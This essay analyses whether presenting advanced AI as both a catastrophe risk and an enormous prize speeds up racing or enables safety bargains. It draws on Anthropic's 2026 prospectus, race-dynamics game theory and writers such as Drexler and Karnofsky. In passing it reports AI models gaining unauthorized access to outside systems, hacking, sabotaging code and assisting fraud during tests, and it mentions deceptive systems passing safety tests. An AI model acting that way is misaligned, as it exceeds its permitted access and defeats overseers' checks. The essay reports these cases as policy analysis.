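# Does Presenting Advanced AI as Both a Catastrophe Risk and an Enormous Prize Help or Hurt Safety Coordination?

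## What the double message says and what it might change

Dual framing means presenting advanced AI as both a possible catastrophe and an enormous prize. AI companies, governments and safety advocates do this, and most of them have in mind transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some observers think the double message convinces every developer that coming second would be a disaster, and so speeds up a race in which safety work gets dropped. Others think it gives rivals a reason to hold back together, since none of them would get the prize if there were a catastrophe. Voters and legislators hear the message too, and may act on it whatever the companies do.

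Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, presented AI to investors as both an enormous prize and a catastrophe risk in 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Reporters obtained a draft of its prospectus in late September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the draft as laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

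That pairing is slightly too neat, because the dollar figure may not be Anthropic's own. In *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, the Reuters report that Basu was summarizing, Wang (2026) wrote only that the sale could value the company at more than $2 trillion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, left the price blank. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion of stock. The company's own description of the prize was less numerical and more ambitious. It told investors that it aimed to "bring forth an age of miracles", a phrase that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, set beside the warnings.

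*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic wrote that advanced systems pose these risks if people develop and operate them without enough safeguards and oversight. The company singled out systems that are misused, copied or turned into weapons, and highly autonomous systems.

Readers of the filing disagree about how much weight it gave the danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called it unusually candid and counted 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. But American law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and most of those words concern such risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic counted harms as costs to its shareholders and left out the harm its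 products might do to everyone else. After a close reading, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that existential risk appeared only briefly and in the passive voice, and concluded that the company was playing the danger down. Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because Anthropic told investors far more about catastrophe than other companies do, but in a milder tone than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses elsewhere. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

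### Danger, prize and rivalry

People who argue about dual framing often conflate separate claims. The danger claim is that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the prize claim is that it will bring very large benefits or power. Speakers often add a rivalry claim, that whoever develops advanced AI first gains a lasting advantage over everyone else.

None of these claims implies the others. A campaigner for a permanent ban can make the danger claim alone. President Trump came close to making only the prize claim in September 2026, when, as Basu reported, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he said would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. And someone can believe in a vast prize while rejecting the rivalry claim, because many of the promised benefits can be shared. A cure for a disease, for example, also helps people who did not invent it. Much of the argument about racing depends on the winner's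 share of the prize, which is separate from the prize's size.

Readers sometimes supply the rivalry claim themselves. Discussing the leaked draft in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, the technology blogger John Gruber (2026) argued that the share sale makes sense only to someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence that will then take over the world. The Reuters sentence he was discussing was about AI in general and its effects on the global economy. A $2 trillion valuation doesn't require belief in such a takeover either. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, cited the investment firm Theory Ventures, which estimated that this valuation would require 50% growth. Its partner Tomasz Tunguz used ordinary investor's reasoning, citing fast growth, high margins and an operating profit in favor of a very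 large valuation, and $637 billion of computing commitments and fickle customers against it.

Anthropic did write about rivals. Ortutay quoted its concern that without enough computing power it might fail to train models that keep up with those of competitors. Any company in a competitive market could write that, and it falls well short of the rivalry claim. Mowshowitz's reading of the business plan comes closer. He takes its core to be "closing the loop", meaning using AI systems to improve AI systems, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. A lead that grew this way would be hard to catch. So the prospectus contains the danger claim and the prize claim outright, along with a commercial version of the rivalry claim that a nervous competitor could easily read as the full one.

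The term "dual-use" can also cause confusion because it usually describes technology with both civilian and military applications, such as drones or advanced chips. Anthropic has a dispute of that kind too. Nolan recounted that the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When people call the double message "dual-use", they mean dual framing. An AI system with no military use could still pose a risk of catastrophe and offer a chance of abundance.

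A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by how someone presents a matter while the facts stay the same. For example, patients may accept an operation more readily when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. Much of what people call framing in AI also adds new information, or at least a new allegation. This happens when a developer says that AI might cause a catastrophe and the listener had never considered it. If the listener's view then changes, the emphasis may have had little to do with it.

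### Statements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has combined the claims in different ways over the years. In its 2018 charter, it promised to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit all of humanity, which presents AGI as a prize that can be shared. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also expressed concern about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and pledged to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. A count of how often companies mention a race would not distinguish such warnings from arguments for racing.

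By February 2023, when chief executive Sam Altman published the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI was making all three claims. Altman wrote that the upside of AGI was so great that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable, and that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential. He also made the rivalry claim, warning of the harm an autocratic regime could do with a decisive lead in superintelligence, so that losing to the wrong rival became one of the dangers.

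Altman's statement of September 2026 was narrower. Basu reported that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Taken alone, that implies some danger but doesn't mention a prize. OpenAI's private fundraising did suggest one, since the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, states both basic claims in its first sentence, that AGI promises transformative benefits and that it poses significant risks. The risks it considers are harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. The paper gives no reason why Google should reach AGI before anyone else, but this may mean little, since a technical safety paper would be an odd place to make that case.

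### What counts as safety coordination

Safety coordination covers the steps that rival companies or states take together to limit shared risks. The steps differ so much in cost that they are best thought of as rungs on a ladder:

1. **Incident hotlines.** Rivals tell one another about an accident or an attack while it is under way.
2. **Routine exchange of failures.** Developers share what went wrong in testing. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security evaluations, as Mills reported. An exchange would send such findings to competitors as a matter of course.
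3. **Common tests.** Everyone measures dangerous abilities in the same way, so that results are comparable.
4. **Outside inspection.** Auditors or evaluators check a developer's work from within. Six companies accepted a loose version in the White House accord of September 29, 2026, a one-page pact that provides for outside evaluators and that Trump called "morally binding".
5. **Shared thresholds.** Rivals promise the same safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability.
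6. **Agreed limits on pace.** Rivals slow down together. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

The least demanding coordination steps expose a company to little more than some embarrassment. The most demanding ones require it to slow down, and it needs to know that the others have done the same. Anthropic seems willing to act alone only up to a point. According to Mowshowitz, it will accept embedded evaluators even if no other company does, but it will adopt the rest of its pacing proposal, which Amodei argued for in a September 2026 essay, only if the whole industry does. So the double message could plausibly help with some steps and hurt with others. A rival that fears accidents will answer a hotline, but it may refuse to slow down by even a week if it also believes that the winner takes everything.

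### How words could change conduct

If the double message matters, some mechanism must connect it to what people do, such as whether developers slow down or speed up. There are at least three candidates.

The most obvious thing the double message might change is belief. Investors, officials and engineers hear it and revise their view of what is at stake and what they would sacrifice. Whether this makes them speed up or slow down is not obvious in advance, because a bigger prize makes haste more tempting while a bigger danger makes it riskier. Anthropic's share sale is a weak test of the effect. Buyers took $81 billion of stock after reading about existential risk, so the danger claim did not scare them off. It may still have lowered the price they would pay, or raised it if they took the warning as proof of the technology's power.

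The promise of a prize can also draw in new investors, and the warning of danger can draw in politicians. Wang noted that the share sale would bring public investors into a race that venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds and large technology companies had so far paid for. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the British politician Darren Jones had written to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to ask for a treaty on superintelligence. Jones observed that the debate ran from fears for humanity's survival to suspicions of "marketing hype" before share sales. He wrote that "Either way, governments must now step in", so his call for action did not depend on believing the companies.

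Finally, rivals try to judge a company's intentions from what it says. A company that calls for restraint may be telling competitors that it would slow down if they did, but they have reason to doubt this when the company gives up nothing by saying it. Amodei had called for a slower pace of new capabilities, yet Anthropic released its Opus 5.5 model in September 2026 to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to Wang. A competitor could conclude that the appeal was insincere, or that Anthropic would like to slow down but will not do it alone.

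Competitors learn little about Anthropic's plans from a catastrophe warning in its prospectus. A company can face lawsuits over what it tells investors, which might make a prospectus more believable than a speech. Chakravorti pointed out that Anthropic even lists its own public statements about AI risk as a liability, since they "may be used against us in litigation". But the legal pressure is mostly to disclose risks, because investors sue over the ones a company hid. A lawyer will therefore advise including the warning, whatever the company intends to do about the risk.

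### Why cause is hard to prove

The effects worth testing are those on racing, bargains and policy. Racing means giving up safety work or caution to move faster than a rival, so speed alone does not count. Bargains are agreements on any rung of the ladder. Policy includes laws, national strategies and the public opinion behind them. All three effects are hard to isolate because the framing changes at the same time as the systems' real capability and the commercial interests of the people talking about them.

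The last days of September 2026 show how hard these are to separate. Anthropic's research had found models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in controlled tests. OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, and the *New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier. Both companies were raising or preparing to raise enormous sums. The leaked prospectus put "existential risks" into the headlines, and within a day or so the companies had signed the White House accord. Basu presented the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures, but the timing fits two other explanations equally well. Years of warnings may have taught officials how to interpret such failures, or the companies may have wanted to head off stricter laws.

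Commercial interest is the most awkward confounder because it can produce both the double message and the racing. Ortutay wrote that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, as the company courts business customers by stressing safety. Mills described how shareholder pressure to build better models than competitors could bring the company's ambitions into conflict with its safety commitments. A company with both incentives might talk about danger and prize while racing hard, even if the talk had no influence on the racing. Conviction could have the same result, since people who sincerely think AI is the most consequential technology in history are more likely than others to found an AI company and to describe AI in these terms.

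Researchers can remove some of this confusion, but each method has limits. In a survey experiment, they can hold the facts fixed and vary the wording at random. This isolates the wording's effect, but only on the opinions of people who do not run laboratories. In a mathematical model of a race, they can raise the danger and hold everything else constant, but the result depends on how they assume developers behave. National policies and actual agreements show how the people who matter behaved, but those people's rhetoric was not assigned at random, so its effect is harder to isolate.

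## The case that the message speeds up the race

Critics of dual framing worry that it makes powerful people want AI sooner. Their argument depends more on the danger claim than on the prize claim. A machine that could take control away from all of humanity could presumably take it away from a rival government too, so anyone who warns presidents and investors about such a machine is also describing the most powerful tool ever made. Some listeners will conclude that nobody should build it, but others will want to build it before someone worse does.

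These reactions don't cancel out. If the warning puts off ninety-nine people who were never going to build AI and inspires one who then does, the other developers have a new competitor to worry about. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 *Nature* editorial that the AI Now Institute republished, also argued that the message fuels competition. It said that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for control of it, brings tech companies investment, and weakens the case for regulating them.

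### Drawing attention to AI

A warning can increase a danger without giving away any secrets. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, catalogues the ways true information can do harm. One category, also listed in the online summary *Types of information hazards*, is the attention hazard, in which merely drawing attention to an especially potent idea increases risk, even if people already know the idea. Bostrom reasoned that someone who wants to do harm has too many possible methods to investigate them all, so if defenders spend years discussing viral weapons, their discussion shows him where to look.

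Fusion, biotechnology, quantum computing and AI all compete for money from ambitious governments and billionaires. A famous scientist who warns that AI could decide the future gives these funders a reason to choose AI.

Bostrom's later work may be the best example. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* is mostly a warning that advanced AI could wipe people out, but it also introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as a lead big enough for "complete world domination". According to a Lowy Institute commentary, the term helps make sense of Silicon Valley's views on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the idea became popular in Washington policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. So the warning did give people who want to win the race a vocabulary, but it is much harder to say whether they would have been less ambitious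 without it.

Skepticism about superintelligence may offer some protection against war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will probably underestimate the risk of losing control of AI, but are also less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. A campaigner who convinces them that superintelligence is possible makes them more likely to take the risk of losing control seriously, but also more likely to start such a war.

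A warning can only draw attention to something that people are overlooking. People were overlooking general AI in 2010, but a warning published in 2026 reaches governments that already have AI strategies. Attention hazards therefore explain more about how the race began than about whether talk makes it worse now. Bostrom's category also covers only true information. If the first developer of superintelligence would not gain lasting dominance, the claim that it would is false, and critics need another explanation of how it does harm.

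### How talk of a race could start one

The usual account relies on the security dilemma, in which one side's steps to protect itself make the other feel less safe and respond in kind. AI is especially prone to this because outsiders can't easily tell what a rival has. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A government that can't measure a rival's AI has to rely on what the rival says and what its own companies say about the rival.

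Even with missiles, politicians could exaggerate a rival's lead. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a few long-range missiles. The United States went ahead with a large buildup anyway, and the Soviets spent the rest of the decade catching up.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applied this logic to AI. She argued that American companies and investors direct their talk of a race at Washington, but Chinese leaders can hear it too. If those leaders come to believe that falling behind means permanent subjugation, they will either speed up or try to stop everyone, for instance by disrupting the supply of advanced chips. American hawks can then cite the Chinese reaction as proof that they were right. Werner agrees with the hawks that AI is too powerful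 to let rivals take the lead.

Her evidence is weaker than her logic. She cites a $47.5 billion Chinese chip fund and Chinese export restrictions on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. But China took these steps after the United States restricted chip exports to it, and would probably have done much the same if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race. At most, talk of a race contributed indirectly by helping to bring about the American restrictions.

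Some experimental evidence supports the step from falling behind to taking risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Convincing a rival that it's losing is therefore probably a bad way to make it careful. However, those participants really were behind, and they were playing a game rather than running an AI laboratory.

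Some researchers saw early on that talk of a race could itself do damage. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they wanted people to describe the competition in a way that would encourage collaboration. In a 2019 talk, *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, Ó hÉigeartaigh included the words "Beliefs matter" on a slide and asked whether a race would change once AGI seemed imminent and a lead seemed unassailable.

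He has since become much blunter. In his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he attacked the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to dominate the world. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report in *Against racing to AGI* that he found no support for it in public rhetoric or in the available evidence about investment. He calls the fiction dangerous partly because it could come true, since Chinese leaders who hear often enough that they are in a race may decide to compete.

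A remark reported in a Transformer article suggests that race talk could do harm by weakening the cautious people in the other country, even if it never persuades that country's leaders of anything. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant there complained that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, reported secondhand, and the article's author has also written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

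### From race talk to catastrophe

Rendall and colleagues give the fullest argument that race talk could end in catastrophe. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The first country to build superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others. Governments don't need to be sure of this, only to take it seriously.
2. That possibility risks creating a security dilemma, because neither the United States nor China can comfortably let the other get there first.
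3. A race would expose both countries to three risks, namely losing the race, fighting a war that might turn nuclear, and losing control of AI altogether.
4. Racing makes loss of control more likely. Unsafe AI is quicker and easier to build than safe AI, and a race also reduces the time for safety research and encourages secrecy.
5. China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence.
6. American talk of a race could push China to start.

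They conclude that the United States should avoid provoking China and should work on AI safety both alone and with other countries. Even work done alone could help everyone, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. For much the same reason, the United States shared information with the Soviets during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

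The argument is weak where it connects its second premise to its fifth. It holds that the mere possibility of dominance can start a race, yet China isn't racing, presumably because its leaders don't yet believe that superintelligence is close or that it would bring dominance. The argument therefore depends on whether American talk could convince them. On this point, Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race, and cite Werner. They also concede that Washington isn't racing consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. And they make the danger claim in its strongest form and take the possibility of dominance seriously, so a Chinese official could learn from their own article what they would prefer him not to believe.

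Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had earlier put part of this argument into numbers. They argued against the view that a country should, for its own sake, try to build AGI before its competitors. They scored each outcome by its value to the country making the choice, first as supporters of racing see it, then after counting the dangers of a race, and finally after questioning whether the winner would dominate.

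| Outcome | Supporters' view | After counting the dangers | After also doubting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The supporters' scores form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Counting the dangers makes the outcome worse when both race, but racing is still each country's best choice. It scores 4 rather than 3 if the other country holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other races. The temptation to race alone disappears only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also lower the value of the prize. Among their reasons for doing so are that dominance might require a very long lead, and that a rival could keep the lead short by stealing or copying the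 leader's models.

They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which slightly overstates their case. On the final scores, a country still does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Their case therefore depends on the claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They argue that a country that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary and that mutual restraint is hopeless.

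On the final scores, holding back is the better choice if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, say from 90% to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the scores beyond their order, so the exact threshold means little. Still, it shows that the disagreement is about how much one side's restraint would influence the other. Someone who thinks China will race regardless has little reason to hold back, unless they think a two-sided race is even worse than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't settle what to do if a rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

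### Fear and the founding of the laboratories

The origins of the leading AI companies offer some evidence that fear of AI speeds up its development. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few investors would pay for research on general AI. Legg was already worried about AI, and in 2011 he called it his number one risk for the century. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early backer, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's nonprofit, which Thiel was also funding. Yudkowsky, a writer, had spent years warning that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Another early investor in DeepMind, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, shared his fears.

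The link is even clearer at OpenAI. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he told Elon Musk, who had been issuing similar warnings, in an email that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men and several others launched OpenAI that December, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks, later gave it $30 million. Altman's email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

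Anthropic began in much the same way, but its founders distrusted OpenAI. According to Transformer, they were researchers who had left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them. Tallinn led their first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Musk repeated the pattern in 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and, in the same month, registered a new AI company, xAI.

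In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and that he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. The remark was at least partly a jab at a critic, and Altman has an interest in presenting acceleration as an achievement. But he was in a position to know why he started OpenAI, and the history of DeepMind's funding fits his account.

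So these companies were founded partly out of fear of AI. It's less certain that they made the field more careless. Without a serious competitor in general AI, Google might have moved slowly, and its managers reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out. But if everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the field, there might still have been nearly as many laboratories, with fewer safety researchers in them.

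### *Situational Awareness*

OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the same reasoning to China in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He made the danger claim, warning that superintelligence could escape human control or let a dictatorship last forever. He also made the prize and rivalry claims, writing that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI.

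Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of advanced AI was a reason to build it faster. He expected an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and thought those months would be the most dangerous. In his view, only a country that was far ahead at that point could slow down to work on safety, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He concluded that the United States should race now so that it could stop racing later, and then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime.

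This is a serious argument that someone who sincerely fears AI could accept. Rendall and colleagues object that it depends on China not attacking before the United States pulls ahead, and on Washington wanting to use its lead for safety, which they doubt of the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. The plan also works best if the essay doesn't convince anyone in Beijing, because if China raced in response, the United States would lose the lead it was supposed to use for safety.

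The essay attracted attention and money. Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar buildout of computing and energy, and soon afterward started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. Transformer reported the fund's size as more than $1.5 billion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention reports that the essay was influential in American policy circles. Later in 2024, a congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

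The essay is only partly responsible, since the pitch was already old when it appeared. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Altman told American intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

### Would there have been a race anyway?

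Skeptics can reply that money and visible progress would have drawn the same companies into AI even if nobody had mentioned extinction. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within months Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind were bidding to hire them. In 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun to run an AI laboratory, and he has spent years ridiculing the idea that AI could wipe people out. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while trying to improve machine translation. And Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI, far more than the $30 million from Open Philanthropy.

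This reply works against the strongest claim, that warnings about AI created the race, but is weaker against the claim that they sped it up. DeepMind was looking for money two years before Hinton's breakthrough, and early money matters more than late money because it determines which companies exist when the large investors arrive. Microsoft could invest in OpenAI only because Altman and Musk had been frightened enough to start it. Any estimate of what would have happened without the warnings is unreliable, but a delay of a few years seems at least as plausible as no difference.

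Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes opposing views on whether a faster pace would be bad. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are liable to misjudge one another, so faster development could make the world more stable. Miles Brundage answers that rapid development is already leading companies to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. Kreps's argument gives a reason to welcome faster development, but it doesn't justify cutting corners.

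A more damaging reply is that the rivalry claim causes the harm that critics blame on the danger and prize claims. Most of the literature in this debate is about rivalry. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about race rhetoric, and "The Most Dangerous Fiction" is about a story about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames the arms-race narrative for weakening regulation. Werner's history of the industry also supports this reply. She recalls that the leading laboratories used to talk about both benefits for all humanity and safety risks, which is dual framing without the rivalry claim. She wants them to return to it.

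Even the rivalry claim doesn't justify a race by itself. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* identifies a further claim that the case for racing needs, which is that trying to build AI capable of giving a decisive advantage is America's best bet even after rivals react. A person can believe that such AI is possible and still think that rivals' reactions would make trying to build it a bad bet.

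It's hard to blame one claim alone for speeding up the race, because speakers often combine claims. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and safety organizations of using the arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks" together to justify putting AI into military systems at lower safety standards than engineers have traditionally required. Their complaint is about the combination, so it can't show what the danger claim would do alone.

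The founding of OpenAI comes closer to such a test, because Altman's email didn't mention China or world domination. He thought that AI was dangerous, that someone would build it anyway, and that Google shouldn't be first. Removing the rivalry claim from public speech would not have stopped him, because he had reason to compete if he thought AI was dangerous and trusted himself more than whoever was ahead, even if he didn't believe that the winner takes everything.

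## The case that the message makes bargains possible

In 2015 nobody was offering Sam Altman anything in return for holding back, and a defender of dual framing can say that this was the real problem. Rivals make deals when they see a loss they would all suffer and a gain they could divide, so anyone who wants a deal has to talk about both.

Suppose American negotiators want China to accept a limit on the size of AI training runs. If they mention only the danger, Chinese officials will wonder why a country that is behind should agree to stay behind, and may suspect that the warning is meant to keep it there. If the Americans mention only the prize, they give China a good reason to refuse. Mentioning both gives China a reason to sign, because it would lose its share of the prize in a catastrophe and a limit makes a catastrophe less likely. A country that already receives some of the benefits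 also has something to lose if inspectors catch it cheating.

The message makes a bargain possible only for certain dangers and prizes. If the catastrophe would hurt only the loser, or if the winner could keep everything, neither side has a reason to sign an agreement.

### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, worried that people would hear about the wrong danger. *How to make the best of the most important century?*, which he wrote in 2021, describes two ways of thinking about transformative AI. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing it too hastily, so countries and companies should coordinate to reduce the pressure to race. In the "competition" frame, who develops it first matters most, because they will make the crucial decisions.

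Karnofsky thought the worst outcome would be AI systems with goals of their own pushing humanity aside. He thought it would be almost as bad for rival countries with extremely advanced technology to scramble to outpace or attack one another. It would be better if they negotiated beforehand, and best if they put off every irreversible step until people had worked out what future they wanted. Rivals who disagree about nearly everything else could accept most of this ranking, so the caution frame suits bargaining.

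He took both frames seriously but expected people to overrate competition, because helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a disaster nobody intended. People are also too sure who the good guys are, and speeding up a favorite laboratory can be lucrative.

Karnofsky's later essay *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* describes how a warning can backfire. Suppose you want to convince a friend that AI could be very powerful and that building it carelessly could be dangerous. The point about power is easier to understand, so your friend grasps that and rushes to help the right people build AI first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases but gave no examples. The founding of OpenAI would be an obvious candidate.

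He therefore advised against saying only that AI is hugely important and may arrive soon, or only that it is dangerous without explaining how, since "dangerous" suggests "powerful". He wanted people to explain that AI could turn against whoever builds it and that a deceptive system could pass safety tests. He also wanted them to insist that developers demonstrate safety before deploying a powerful system.

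A warning that AI could escape its builders' control can give rival governments a reason to bargain, because both sides would share the loss. If they are warned only that terrorists or dictators could misuse AI, they may see it as a weapon to get before their enemies do. But the warning about losing control didn't stop OpenAI's founders from trying to build it, and knowing about a shared loss doesn't produce a bargain if each side thinks it is the careful one.

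Karnofsky's advice also leaves out half of the bargain, because hardly any of the messages he wanted to spread are about the prize. He did suggest, though he was "not at all sure", that realistic descriptions of a world transformed by AI might make people less eager to rush. Such descriptions would use the prize to inspire awe, but they would not give rivals anything to divide.

### Why a bigger prize might be easier to share

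The engineer Eric Drexler has made the most careful argument that the size of the prize helps. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he starts with two countries dividing a fixed amount of resources, so one can gain only if the other loses. He then asks what happens if AI multiplies the total by a thousand, assuming that each doubling of resources is worth about as much as the last.

Taking natural logarithms, and starting with two countries that each have half of the present total, gives these figures:

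| What one country ends up with | Resources | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's total | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% of today's total | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Half of a thousandfold total | 500 | 6.9 |
| 90% of a thousandfold total | 900 | 7.5 |

Today, one country can gain only by taking from the other. After the expansion, a country that settles for half gets 92% of the benefit it would get from taking nearly everything. Drexler concludes that securing a decent share matters far more than enlarging it.

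However, the extra gain from grabbing 90% is 0.6 in both cases, so on this model the temptation to be greedy doesn't shrink, although the amount a greedy country puts at risk does grow. Drexler concedes in a footnote that the logarithmic model treats the two temptations as equal, but replies that real people care much more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a fortune. If he is wrong about that, his argument depends on the danger claim. A country otherwise certain to win 90% by fighting should still prefer an even split if the fight had more than about an 8% chance of leaving it where it is today. It should be even more cautious if the fight could also destroy it.

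Drexler's argument also requires leaders to foresee the whole expansion and treat it as a single decision. That might be the best argument for talking about the prize, since nobody will hold back for the sake of abundance they don't expect. But AI's benefits arrive one model and one contract at a time, and each may look worth fighting over.

Abundance can't provide everything people want. Drexler admits that some people want status or power over others, and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he writes that abundance deals with the motive for conflict but doesn't provide security. A country may be satisfied with half of everything and still fear that its neighbor will use the other half to attack it.

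In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler puts rough numbers on the problem. Mutual cooperation is worth 95 to each country. If one country dominates, it gets 100 and the other gets −100, and if both try to dominate, neither knows which it will get. Drexler says that states would cooperate if they had "mutual confidence" and chose rationally. Cooperation depends heavily on that confidence, because a country that expects its rival to cooperate still gains 5 points by betraying it, a figure he jokes may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary.

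Drexler expects advanced AI to provide the confidence by designing defenses that make attacks pointless and inspections that reveal threats without revealing other secrets. So very capable AI would have to come before a full settlement. This worries Drexler less than it would worry Karnofsky, because Drexler thinks people can organize AI systems around bounded tasks and keep them under control.

Drexler also offers advice about tone, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish a rival who refuses, whereas a warning describes what will follow from the situation anyway. Telling Beijing that an AI race could destroy both countries is a warning. Drexler thinks such warnings are less provocative than threats and may be more credible.

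### Paying for restraint

If leaders don't trust a promise of future abundance, richer countries could start sharing now. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three things countries could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and training; access to finished systems; and money. They point out that countries could offer benefits only to recipients that adopt common safety standards. Sharing could also make a race less intense by leaving the losers better off.

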